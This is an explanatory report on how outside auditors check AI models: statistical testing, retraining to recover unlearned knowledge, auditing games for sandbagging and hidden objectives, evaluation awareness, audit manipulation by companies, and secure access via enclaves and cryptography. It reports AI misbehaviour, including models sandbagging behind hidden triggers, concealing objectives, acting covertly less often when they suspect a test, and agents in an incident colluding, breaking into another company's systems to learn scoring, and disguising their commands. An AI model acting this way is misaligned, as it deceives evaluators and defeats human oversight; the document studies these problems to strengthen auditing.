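An authority's power to demand a model's weights, rather than ask for them, matters only if auditors with deeper access find problems that other auditors miss. Experiments suggest they sometimes do, depending on the claim they are checking and the quality of their tools.

### How many clean tests are enough

As explained earlier, an auditor needs about 30,000 clean tests to support the invented company's claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its medical assistant's conversations contain dangerous advice. The same calculation gives a general rule. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so an auditor who runs *n* tests and finds them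 all clean can rule out any rate above about 3/*n*.

With 300 clean tests, the auditor can show only that the rate of dangerous advice is below 1 in 100. Even after 30,000 clean tests, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day could still give dangerous advice in up to 10,000 of them. To lower that limit to ten a day, the auditor would need 30 million clean tests.

An honest company could easily fail a test that allows no dangerous conversations. If its true rate were 1 in 20,000, half the rate it claims, 30,000 test conversations would all be safe only 22% of the time. In a larger test of 200,000 conversations, the auditor could accept up to 12 dangerous ones at the same level of confidence, and this company would pass about 79% of the time.

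The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. An auditor who rewords 300 questions a hundred times each learns much less than one who asks 30,000 different questions. Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor's choice of questions can bias the results. For example, an auditor might write short, clear questions about medicines, while a real user might mention a second medicine twenty messages into a conversation about sleep.

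A random sample of deployment logs avoids this problem, but the auditor still needs just as many conversations, and the logs will not show how the assistant responds to an attack nobody has tried.

### The argument for looking inside

To check some claims, an auditor needs to know the worst a model could do, however rarely it happens. Casper and colleagues compare black-box testing to judging software without reading or changing its code. Auditors can use a model's internals to find harms they would otherwise miss, so this access can be useful even if they test only for harm and leave the causes to engineers, as Cathy O'Neil recommended in the reply described earlier.

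Gradients let an auditor calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, instead of trying prompts one after another. Activations may show what a model is representing when that isn't evident from its answer. Documents help the auditor decide what to test.

Deeper access can make an audit worse in practice, even though an auditor with white-box access can still do everything a black-box auditor can. Some white-box tools produce false alarms, and auditors have limited time. Casper and colleagues based their case for deeper access mainly on a review of existing techniques. Several later experiments compared what auditors found with different tools.

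### Retraining a model to see what it knows

The clearest evidence for deeper access comes from models whose developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to make it forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved versions at different stages and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models.

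They then tried to get the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and six changed the model's activations or weights. The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that some of the models answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
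| Original model, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection for unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor limited to prompts would probably have concluded that representation rerouting had worked. But retraining the model with at most 128 examples and 16 updates to its weights brought back most of the knowledge. Only tamper attack resistance held up well, but it damaged the model so badly that its writing was often not fluent.

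The better of two retraining attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI supplied another prompt attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and retraining matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues conclude that retraining gives a cautious estimate of what an attacker might achieve with a prompt not yet invented.

The estimate may be too cautious for a closed product, because ordinary users cannot retrain the model, but it is much more realistic if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. All 65 models were built from the same small model, so larger models may behave differently. Auditors can run such tests elsewhere with *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that collects attacks, defences and standard measurements.

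### Models that hide their abilities

A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that UK AISI ran to see whether auditors could detect it. One team prepared five models and made two of them perform badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were harmless. A second team of three or four people had to work out which were which.

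The auditors first had 160 person-hours with the weights but could not retrain the models. They read the models' answers, tried different prompts and trained probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in the activations. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could retrain the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

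| Model | Truth | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

Without retraining the models, the auditors classified one correctly and judged only Cedar fit to release. Cedar's builders had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked ordinary. The auditors exposed Cedar by retraining it on a single correct answer to a test question, after which its scores rose sharply.

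They still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance. They never retrained Yew, and they ran out of time to retrain Oak on hacking tasks, the only tasks on which it was sandbagging. Later analysis showed that training Oak on a single example would have raised its score on those tasks by about 35 percentage points.

The probes had pointed to Cedar in the first round, but the auditors did not trust them enough to act on the result. They had some reason for doubt, because the opposing team had trained Baobab and Oak to overuse double negatives, which set off the probes even when the model was not hiding anything.

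Retraining also improved some of the harmless models. For example, it raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, so an auditor cannot treat every improvement as proof of sandbagging. But an auditor can use a model's score after retraining to judge how dangerous it is without knowing whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use retraining in this way for now.

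These results come from one team of auditors, who examined the same five models in both rounds, so they may have benefited from the extra time as well as the extra access. They had done better in an earlier practice round against simpler models, when they used only prompts and transcripts to catch one of two sandbagging models and accused none of the harmless ones. Black-box testing is much weaker against someone seriously trying to deceive the auditor.

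### Searching for a hidden aim

Finding an aim that a model conceals is a more open-ended task, because the auditor does not know what to look for. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then had four teams with different access examine the model. Three teams found the objective, but four teams are too few to tell how much of the difference in results came from access and how much from skill.

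In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with an AI agent in place of human auditors. They built 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

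With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write the openings of many different documents, which the target model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The next two best tools were also black-box. One made the target write the user's side of a conversation, and the other supplied the first words of the target's answer.

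White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but slightly lowered it on models that had received stronger training against confessing. The worst tool altered activations to make a model more honest, and success fell to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time following false leads.

This result weakens the case for giving auditors access to a model's activations, but it also shows that they need more than an ordinary user account. The best black-box tools require control over the raw text the model receives, which consumer chatbots do not normally offer. The agent, based on the fairly small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also used its tools badly. It never tried the simpler version of the text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. A better investigator might learn more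 from the model's internals.

In the group of models that was hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a behaviour planted by brief retraining may be easier to find than one that develops gradually in a large commercial model.

### Companies that answer auditors differently

In these experiments, the auditors knew they had the right model, but a real company could give auditors better answers than it gives its users. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public ad library. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements the regulators would have found.

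A company may need to change only a few answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor sends a lender 400 invented applications, half from men and half from women, and the gap between their approval rates is one percentage point too large. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or half a point, so the lender can pass by changing two. In general, the smallest number of changes is the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group.

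The auditor can include some applications whose true results they already know, perhaps because they submitted them earlier as ordinary customers. But if the lender changes two answers in 400, 20 such checks will catch it only about 10% of the time. Godinot and colleagues suggest hiding the real questions in a much longer list. The lender would have to answer the whole list, and the auditor would use cryptography to collect only the answers they want, without the lender learning which ones. To be confident of passing, the lender would have to falsify many more answers, which would make it easier to catch.

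Asking more questions doesn't help an auditor if the company controls how every answer is delivered. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove this for audits of yes-or-no decisions in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. The company can connect the auditor to a separate, fairer model whose answers are perfectly consistent, so the auditor needs a second source, such as the results that ordinary users see. In a simulation, comparing the two sources on 127 of 750 queries detected manipulation 70% of the time.

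Auditors must also keep their own reference data secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a company knows what the auditor considers plausible, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. This is a good reason to limit a company's records of what evaluators ask, which the trade groups wanted to keep.

After the audit, a company might also switch to a less fair model that gives the same answers to every question the auditor asked. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers this case. Repeating the old questions would not reveal the switch, so each new audit needs new ones.

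White-box access alone does not solve this problem, because the weights an auditor examines could belong to a different model from the one on sale. The auditor can compare the examined model's answers with those users receive. Stronger methods use cryptographic proofs or secure hardware. Godinot and colleagues note that the proofs usually need the company's cooperation and can take a lot of computing power, while secure hardware requires trust in its manufacturer.

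Most of this research concerns yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so a mismatch between two answers proves little. An auditor of the medical assistant would have to compare the rate of dangerous advice in tests with the rate in the logs, which takes many more conversations.

Nearly all of this research also assumes that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers auditors who pool their results, one of whom might submit false ones. Its method compares each auditor's new reports with that auditor's earlier ones.

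### Models that recognise a test

Even if a company is completely honest, its model may behave better during an audit because it can tell that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Developers have reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all sometimes speculated in their reasoning about whether they were being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that evaluators should now assume that evaluation awareness affects every black-box test.

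Apollo ran an experiment with OpenAI on a model called o3. When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the model's chain of thought, the rate at which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. A test that o3 recognised could therefore have made it look considerably safer than it was.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of this in the activations of its model Mythos Preview 6.5% of the time, but the model mentioned that it might be in a test only 0.8% of the time. An outside evaluator who could read only the chain of thought would have missed most of these cases.

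Apollo Research wants evaluators to get the model's full chain of thought and activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to retrain the model. If a company can suppress a model's awareness of being tested by altering its activations, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. In general, they should get whatever access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it.

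The last recommendation is the most persuasive, because an outsider cannot check a company's result without repeating the experiment. The case for access to activations is weaker than the case for access to the chain of thought. In the o3 experiment, the researchers had to edit the model's reasoning, which they could do without seeing its activations. Apollo runs evaluations of this kind, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

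Methods that read or change activations can also mislead an auditor. The probes in UK AISI's contest gave wrong results on double negatives, and when Sheshadri and colleagues made models more "honest", the models reported faults they did not have. If a model behaves worse after an evaluator suppresses its awareness of a test, the alteration itself may be partly responsible. The evaluator should at least check whether random changes of the same size have a similar effect.

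Apollo Research argues that training can keep something out of a model's answers more easily than out of its activations. That is plausible, but Taylor and colleagues cite research showing that developers can also train a model to evade tools that read its activations. Taylor's team barred this tactic from their contest, so the probes might do worse against a developer who used it.

Deployment logs are a partial alternative, since most conversations with real users are not tests. They can show how a model behaves in common situations but are less useful for rare ones, such as when it could disable a safeguard unnoticed.

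### What records revealed about the OpenAI incident

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the main questions were what the agents had done and why. Hugging Face could examine the intrusion on its own systems, but only OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn from such records.

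METR's investigators read messages the agents had sent each other and about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI's software would score their work, rather than to steal the answers. The investigators could hardly have learned this by testing a model from outside.

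METR significantly revised its report after OpenAI gave it a broader set of records. It first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, by searching more simply for any agent that had used the main message board. Working from the first set, METR had even mistaken an agent's name, which appeared often in the messages, for a phase of the agents' project.

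The investigators checked the new collection by picking 100 messages at random and looking in it for the agents that had written them. They concluded that it covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity in the period they were studying. An auditor of the medical assistant could run a similar check by tracing a random sample of user-reported conversations back to the company's logs.

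In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their actions by making the record show a different command from the one they ran. The cases METR found were small and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better-disguised ones.

METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for people to read in six days, so it had AI agents do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

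OpenAI set the dates METR could cover. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched ones METR had proposed earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI had shut down the main model, so the investigators could not query it to test whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not examine how its training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has called for fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months and would try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs. In October METR also reported weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents.

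### Which claims need which access

The table matches common claims to the least access that would let an auditor check them properly.

| Claim | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| The assistant can give dangerous medical advice | An ordinary account |
| It does so in fewer than 1 in 10,000 real conversations | A random sample of logs, with a way to check that it is complete |
| A lender's software treats men and women alike | Many queries, plus real decisions to compare with the answers |
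| Users cannot get round the safeguards | Many queries, with the filters on and off; retraining for a more cautious estimate |
| The model has lost its dangerous knowledge | Retraining |
| The model is not hiding its abilities | Retraining on the tasks in question |
| The model behaves equally well when it does not suspect a test | The chain of thought and the ability to edit it; probably activations too |
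| The company knows what caused an incident | Transcripts, training records and interviews with staff |

The experiments support letting auditors retrain a model, which Charnock and colleagues include in AL2, much more strongly than giving them access to its activations, which AL3 adds. Tools that read or change activations have given promising results but also many false alarms. An evaluator who has to choose should probably ask to retrain the model before asking to see its activations. Evaluators should probably also ask for enough time to use their access. UK AISI's auditors had all the access they needed but missed Oak because they ran out of time.

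## Can models, training data and logs be opened without leaks?

Auditors can learn a great deal by retraining a model or reading its logs, but this access could also let someone steal the model, find ways around its filters, or read what users told it in confidence. Companies can already protect a model fairly well while an outsider works on it. Users' conversations are harder to protect, because removing personal details can also remove what the auditor needs to see.

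### The RUSI taskforce's list of risks

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe what could go wrong when outside evaluators examine a closed model. They wrote the report for RUSI, a London defence think tank, with support from Google. It draws on three online workshops in late 2025 and the views of 39 experts, some from AI companies. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers, but not regulators.

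The report lists seven kinds of risk. Someone could steal the model, learn enough about the company's methods to build a similar model, tamper with the model, or bypass its safeguards. Sensitive material could also leak by accident, a thief could obtain an evaluator's password, or an evaluator's account could stay open after their work ends.

The report's summary mentions six types of access, which its table of ratings splits into eight. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. "Medium" means the access helps an attacker significantly, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. A dash means the report gives no rating.

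| Access | Theft of the model | Copying of methods | Tampering | Bypassed safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen passwords | Access that outlasts the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
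| Settings, such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Servers | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access carries some risk. They consider changing a model's internals the most dangerous type, and queries and test results the least dangerous. They also warn that stolen passwords and forgotten accounts make every other risk worse.

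These ratings are expert judgements, based partly on research and public incidents, and the report calls them indicative. They describe what an attacker could do with each type of access, not how much risk an auditor adds. For example, queries are rated "high" for bypassing safeguards, but any customer can already send them.

Retraining access did best in the experiments described earlier, but it gets some of the worst security ratings because it counts as changing a model's internals. The conflict is smaller than those ratings suggest, since tampering is dangerous mainly if the altered model reaches users. A company can let auditors retrain a separate copy on the company's servers, then delete it. The report recommends this kind of isolated retraining.

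The table has no row for deployment logs. It mostly covers what a company could lose, so it includes little about the people who use the product.

### Leaks that have happened

The report uses real incidents to illustrate the risks it describes, but few of them involved anyone evaluating a model. The closest is the leak of LLaMA, a language model whose weights Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Structured access is meant to avoid handing over weights in this way.

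A company working for Anthropic left a folder open to anyone on the internet. It contained guidance on which websites to use when refining Anthropic's models. Business Insider found the folder, and there was no evidence of misuse. Thieves have also stolen access tokens from Salesloft, which supplies a sales chatbot, and used them to take large amounts of its customers' data. They could steal from an evaluator with poor security in the same way.

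Hurel and colleagues describe no case of an evaluator leaking a closed model, its training data or its users' conversations. This is only mildly reassuring, because evaluators have rarely had enough access to leak much.

Evaluators also have information to protect, because their test questions may end up in a model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such contamination in about half of the 31 models examined. Developers often pick up public test questions by accident when they collect text from the web. A private test is safer, but an evaluator who runs it through a company's ordinary interface still reveals every question to the company.

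### Opening a model

Output probabilities can reveal a model's size. Before it writes each word, a language model gives a score to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. It calculates these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, perhaps 8,000 long, so the scores follow patterns. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out the length of the shorter list, which is a clue to the model's size. Papers by Hurel and colleagues and by Charnock and colleagues both cite researchers who used probabilities to steal part of a commercial model.

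That is far from stealing the whole model. A company can reduce the risk by rounding the probabilities or showing only the few that matter for a test, though either step makes them slightly less useful.

A competitor can also train a new model on an existing model's answers, which is called distillation. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this by sending OpenAI's models automated queries on a large scale. Distillation doesn't require an auditor's access, so a company that sells its model to the public already runs this risk, and an auditor's test questions add little to it.

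The most serious leak would be a copy of the weights. A structured interface keeps the weights on the company's servers, and the company can limit how much data leaves. For example, a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If the company set that limit at one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about five and a half years to extract the whole model, even if nobody noticed.

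A fixed interface only allows the operations its designers thought of. Auditors who work on the company's premises can ask for new analyses as they go, and the company can keep the auditors' devices out of the room. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes how the US government does this with confidential statistics. Approved researchers enter a secure building without electronics and write their analysis on a government computer. They leave without results, and an employee then reviews the project, runs the code and sends them the answer.

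This is slow and expensive, but other industries already use similar measures. Charnock and colleagues list document rooms, escorts, background checks and temporary accounts that close automatically. Hurel and colleagues would add physical security keys for logging in and a check of the evaluator's own security before the work starts. None of this needs new technology, but the company has to find staff to run it.

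With either method, auditors will remember what they have seen, so companies still need confidentiality agreements. Both methods may also reveal the auditors' test questions to the company.

### Opening training data

Training data may contain personal information and disputed works. Hurel and colleagues also rate it "high" for helping a rival copy a company's methods. Keeping the data secret does not protect it completely. Hurel and colleagues cite researchers who recovered parts of the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from the model itself.

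Auditors can usually avoid copying the data. They can search it where it is stored, for instance for a particular novel or questions from a public test, and take away only the number of matches. They can also read a random sample on site. Working this way also avoids duplicating works whose use is already in dispute. Publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting in November for a ruling in their case against OpenAI, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

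That lawsuit was also a practical test of searching the data in place. The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024) reports that the newspapers' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data, and that OpenAI's engineers then accidentally erased evidence the searchers had gathered. The arrangement had left both the data and the searchers' work under OpenAI's control. An auditor in this position should insist on separate, regularly backed-up storage that the company's engineers cannot change.

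Outsiders can also search data remotely. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a system built by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. A researcher proposes a question, the owner of the data approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used OpenMined's software to let outsiders investigate a language model's unpublished training data without revealing it. EleutherAI wanted the project to succeed, but a company that feared the answer could refuse the question, so someone else would need the power to overrule the refusal.

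### Opening users' conversations

Companies usually try to protect users by de-identifying logs, which means removing names, phone numbers and other details that point to a person. But the stories people tell chatbots can still identify them. Neighbours may recognise a user who mentions a rare illness, a recent divorce and a job as the village's only vet, even without a name.

The New York Times and other newspapers suing OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI objected that most of them were unrelated to the case. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), it said courts do not let plaintiffs in cases against Google go through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

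Wang refused to reconsider in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that a more senior judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her orders on 5 January. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) lists the safeguards Wang considered sufficient. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, the company would de-identify it, and a court order restricted what the newspapers could do with it. OpenAI told Ars Technica that the newspapers could search the conversations but could not copy or print any that were not directly relevant.

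OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has complied, but the dispute has continued. In March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected works (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, which they accuse of hiding evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026).

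The newspapers say that OpenAI removed so much from the 20 million conversations that they were unusable. They also say that OpenAI told the court that producing logs would be a heavy burden when it already had about 78 million anonymised conversations, which it had used for its own checks. Both allegations appear in a Ukrainian account, Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026).

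OpenAI had a reasonable point about scale. The court ordered 400 times as many conversations as the 50,000 an auditor needed to check the medical assistant's error rate. An auditor also has less reason than an opponent in a lawsuit to look for embarrassing material. But a judge can punish lawyers who misuse what they see, while a company usually has only its contract with the auditor to rely on.

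A company can release totals, such as the number of conversations about health, instead of the conversations themselves. Very small totals can still identify people, so statisticians sometimes add a little random error to each total, a method called differential privacy. Adding or removing one person's data can then change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so choosing a smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. If each person contributes at most one conversation to a count, a standard version of the method gives an average error of 1/ε.

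If ε is 0.5, for example, that factor is about 1.65, and the published count is off by two on average. An error of two hardly matters when 10,000 people asked about their health, but it ruins the test of the medical assistant, where whether the auditor could support the company's claim depended on whether there was one dangerous conversation or two. Differential privacy therefore works much better for common events than for rare ones.

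For rare events, someone outside the company has to read real conversations. A clean room, like the one TikTok uses for researchers, allows this if the auditors can read the text inside it and take out only approved results. As OpenMined suggests, they can also write and test their software on invented conversations first, which reduces the time they spend with real ones. The company should not be able to block a result merely because it is unwelcome.

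OpenMined also points out that an AI company seldom knows what happened to its users after their conversations. To find out whether bad advice harmed anyone, an auditor might need to match those conversations with hospital records. The company and the hospital couldn't simply give each other this data, so the auditor would need a way to combine it while keeping it confidential.

### How a secure enclave works

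A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. An auditor can use one to run a private test on a private model.

1. The company and the auditor share mock versions of the model and the test questions. They use these to write the evaluation program, which both sides then approve.
2. One of them starts an enclave, often on a rented server. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that no outside software can read.
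3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software inside the enclave and signs it, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. Changing a single line of the software would change the fingerprint.
4. The company and the auditor each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they expect.
5. The company sends in the weights, and the auditor sends in the questions, over encrypted connections.
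6. The program runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them. The enclave then deletes everything and shuts down.

The auditor can question the model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions to the company. Both still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that it isn't secretly working with the server's owner.

OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal that used no secret data. GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion weights, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. Agreeing on and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and delivering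 the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent most of the remaining time writing, reviewing and approving the code.

The first test with real secrets came in 2026, when Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute, supplied unused questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from a safety test by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google could not see the questions or the answers.

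Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that this approach removes the need to choose between exposing the test and exposing the model. According to the more cautious technical report, both sides should ideally be able to inspect all the code in the enclave, or at least confirm that the hidden parts use only functions that cannot send data out. Google's software had too many proprietary parts for this, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without a full check. Google also owned the cloud service and ran the system that verified the enclave. AVERI therefore had to trust Google, the company it was trying to keep its questions from, more than the design intends.

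The enclave itself seems to cause little slowdown. Trask and colleagues put it at under 5%, but they took that figure from the chip maker NVIDIA and did not measure it in their own test. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle.

Model size is another problem. The Gemini test ran on a single NVIDIA processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 40 billion weights at two bytes each. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 such processors, all sealed and exchanging encrypted data. The 2024 pilot's report warns that the timing of messages between processors could reveal details of the model, and that attackers have found weaknesses in earlier enclaves.

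Companies have their own reasons to solve these problems. Anthropic has studied similar technology as a way to protect its model weights from theft and keep its users' data private. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on private evaluations.

### What a zero-knowledge proof can confirm

An enclave asks people to trust a chip. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics to show that a statement is true without revealing why.

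A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who thinks they are identical. The friend hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Someone who can see the colours always knows whether the friend swapped them. Someone guessing would be right 20 times in a row with a probability of one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The friend soon has to accept that the balls are different, but never learns which is red.

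To use the same idea for an AI model, the company first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights that doesn't reveal the weights themselves. It then runs the model on an auditor's question and produces a proof that the model with that fingerprint gave the answer. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the model. If the company attached such proofs to the answers its customers receive, the auditor could also confirm that those answers came from the model submitted for audit.

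A proof can also support a claim about data. The company could publish a fingerprint of its training data and prove that a certain book is not in that data. But this would not show that the fingerprint covered all of the training data. To rule out a second, hidden dataset, the company would have to prove that it produced the model from the declared data alone, which means proving the whole training run.

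The main obstacle is the amount of computing required, because a proof has to cover every step of the calculation. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each word performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications per word. Proving all of them takes far more computing than doing them once, and the medical assistant's auditor might need tens of thousands of answers. Charnock and colleagues think both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

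### What auditors can use now

| Safeguard | What it protects | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Work on company premises | Weights, training data and logs | Ready; common in other industries |
| Expiring accounts, security keys and background checks | Everything an evaluator can reach | Ready |
| Structured interface | Weights | Ready for queries, probabilities and retraining; deeper analysis needs more testing |
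| Searches of data in place | Training data and logs | Ready, though the company may see or refuse the questions |
| De-identified samples | Users | Ready, but some people may remain recognisable |
| Differential privacy | Users | Ready for common events; unsuitable for very rare ones |
| Secure enclave | Weights and the auditor's questions | Tested on one smaller commercial model; unproven on the largest |
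| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights and training data | Research |

Companies therefore don't have to wait for better cryptography before they let auditors retrain a model or search its training data. The audit of the medical assistant could also start now. Doctors could read the 50,000 de-identified conversations in a room at the company and request personal details when a case depended on them. They would take away only the number of dangerous answers and the reasons for each verdict.

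## Can auditors stay independent of the companies that admit them?

In the medical example, the doctors who read conversations at the company's offices need its permission to be there. If their verdict is harsh, the company may not invite them back. Most AI auditors are in the same position. The developer decides whether to admit them, can usually end their access, sees the report before the public does, and sometimes pays for it.

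Even an honest auditor who hopes to return next year may give the company the benefit of the doubt on a borderline finding, or drop a line of questioning that annoys the staff. Readers of the audit cannot tell whether this happened, especially if the company has removed some of the evidence.

### Examiners the company can send home

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. Banks cannot remove these supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

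Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it would audit. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

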